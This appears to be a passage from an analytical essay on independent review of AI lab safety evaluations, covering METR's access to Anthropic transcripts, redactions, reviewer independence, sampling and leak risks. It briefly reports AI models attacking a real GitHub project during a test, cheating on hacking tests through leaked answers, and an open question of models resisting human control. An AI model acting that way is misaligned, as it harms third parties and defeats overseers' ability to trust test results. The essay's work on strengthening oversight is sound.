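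On November 27, a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She candidly accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Anthropic could still have let a few committee members, or a technical adviser they trusted, read the unredacted report under supervision without publishing it.

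### Dependence on the lab

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would require METR to withdraw from the work.

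Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have more authority because they work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave. Ending METR's access would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation, since METR could say so publicly and Anthropic has pledged to work with independent evaluators. A company under enough pressure might accept that damage.

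Government testers can partly fill the role of outside reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute ran the test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked the GitHub project, so it had the transcripts without having to ask Anthropic for them. Anthropic published its own assessment alongside the institute's on October 23, and readers could compare the two. The institute still needs the labs' cooperation to test models with their safeguards off. An investigator with subpoena power would depend less on the labs, but no such body exists for AI labs.

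Labs can also make reviews harder to influence by using several reviewers who work independently of each other. If METR and a government institute both read the same random sample of transcripts and publish separately, a lab can't soften the result by staying on good terms with one of them.

### How much a small team can read

METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If such a team did nothing but read, at thirty long runs per person per week, it could read about 825 runs in that time. Although that would be far too few for the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched for incidents, it is plenty for one test. If the 825 runs were a random sample and none contained a given behaviour,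 readers could be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than 0.4% of runs.

A small team therefore needs narrow questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. For a hacking test, the claim might be that no run succeeded by cheating. Reviewers would then know which records to ask for and when they had read enough. A lab might make only claims it expects reviewers to confirm, so reviewers should be able to add their own. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

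Outside review can help even before the reviewers read anything, because a lab that has to hand over a complete set of transcripts must first find out what belongs in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff were assembling transcripts for METR in August when they noticed a set that their first search had missed. That set contained the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

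### Is trust only moved?

A reader who distrusts Anthropic and can't see the evidence now has to trust METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) goes further, arguing that the science of losing control of AI is too young to audit, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk and companies rarely make standardised claims that a reviewer could cleanly check. If the evidence stays private, reviewers can offer only their judgement, which other researchers can't argue with or build standards from.

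This argument is persuasive for broad questions, such as whether a model would resist human control, but less so for most dangerous capability tests. Two competent people who read the same transcript will usually agree on whether the model captured the flag, used a leaked answer or attacked a real company, though they may well disagree about why. When the AI Security Institute and Anthropic studied the GitHub incident, they agreed on what Claude Mythos 5 had done but differed on why newer models behaved better. Labs can therefore rely on private review mostly for facts about runs, and should publish as much of the evidence behind interpretations as possible.

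Reviewers can also earn trust if the lab later publishes some of what they read. Suppose reviewers grade 300 private runs in January, and in July the lab releases 30 of them, picked at random by an outsider. Readers can then compare those 30 grades with the transcripts. If the reviewers had misjudged 10% of all the runs, the released sample would have only about a 4% chance of containing no mistakes.

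Every redaction should have a review date, including those that protect commercial information. Evidence that a lab withholds to avoid helping competitors becomes less useful to them as they catch up, so a review after six or twelve months would make sense. The dates would fit well in METR's table of missing evidence.

Outside reviewers can also leak information. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. It also limits what its own staff know by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased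 model, and they refer to it by a codename. Agreements with outside reviewers cover a handful of people at a time, so the risk is much easier to manage than it was under the failed plan to share the H5N1 methods with flu laboratories around the world.

Having reviewers read the transcripts at the lab, on the lab's computers, removes most of the remaining risk of a leak. But reviewers who leave without a copy can't publish a transcript on the agreed date, or prove that the lab has changed it since they read it. The lab could deposit a copy with a third party, which would release it on that date unless the lab persuaded the third party that the danger remained. Reviewers can also take home a hash of every transcript they read, so they can prove any later change.
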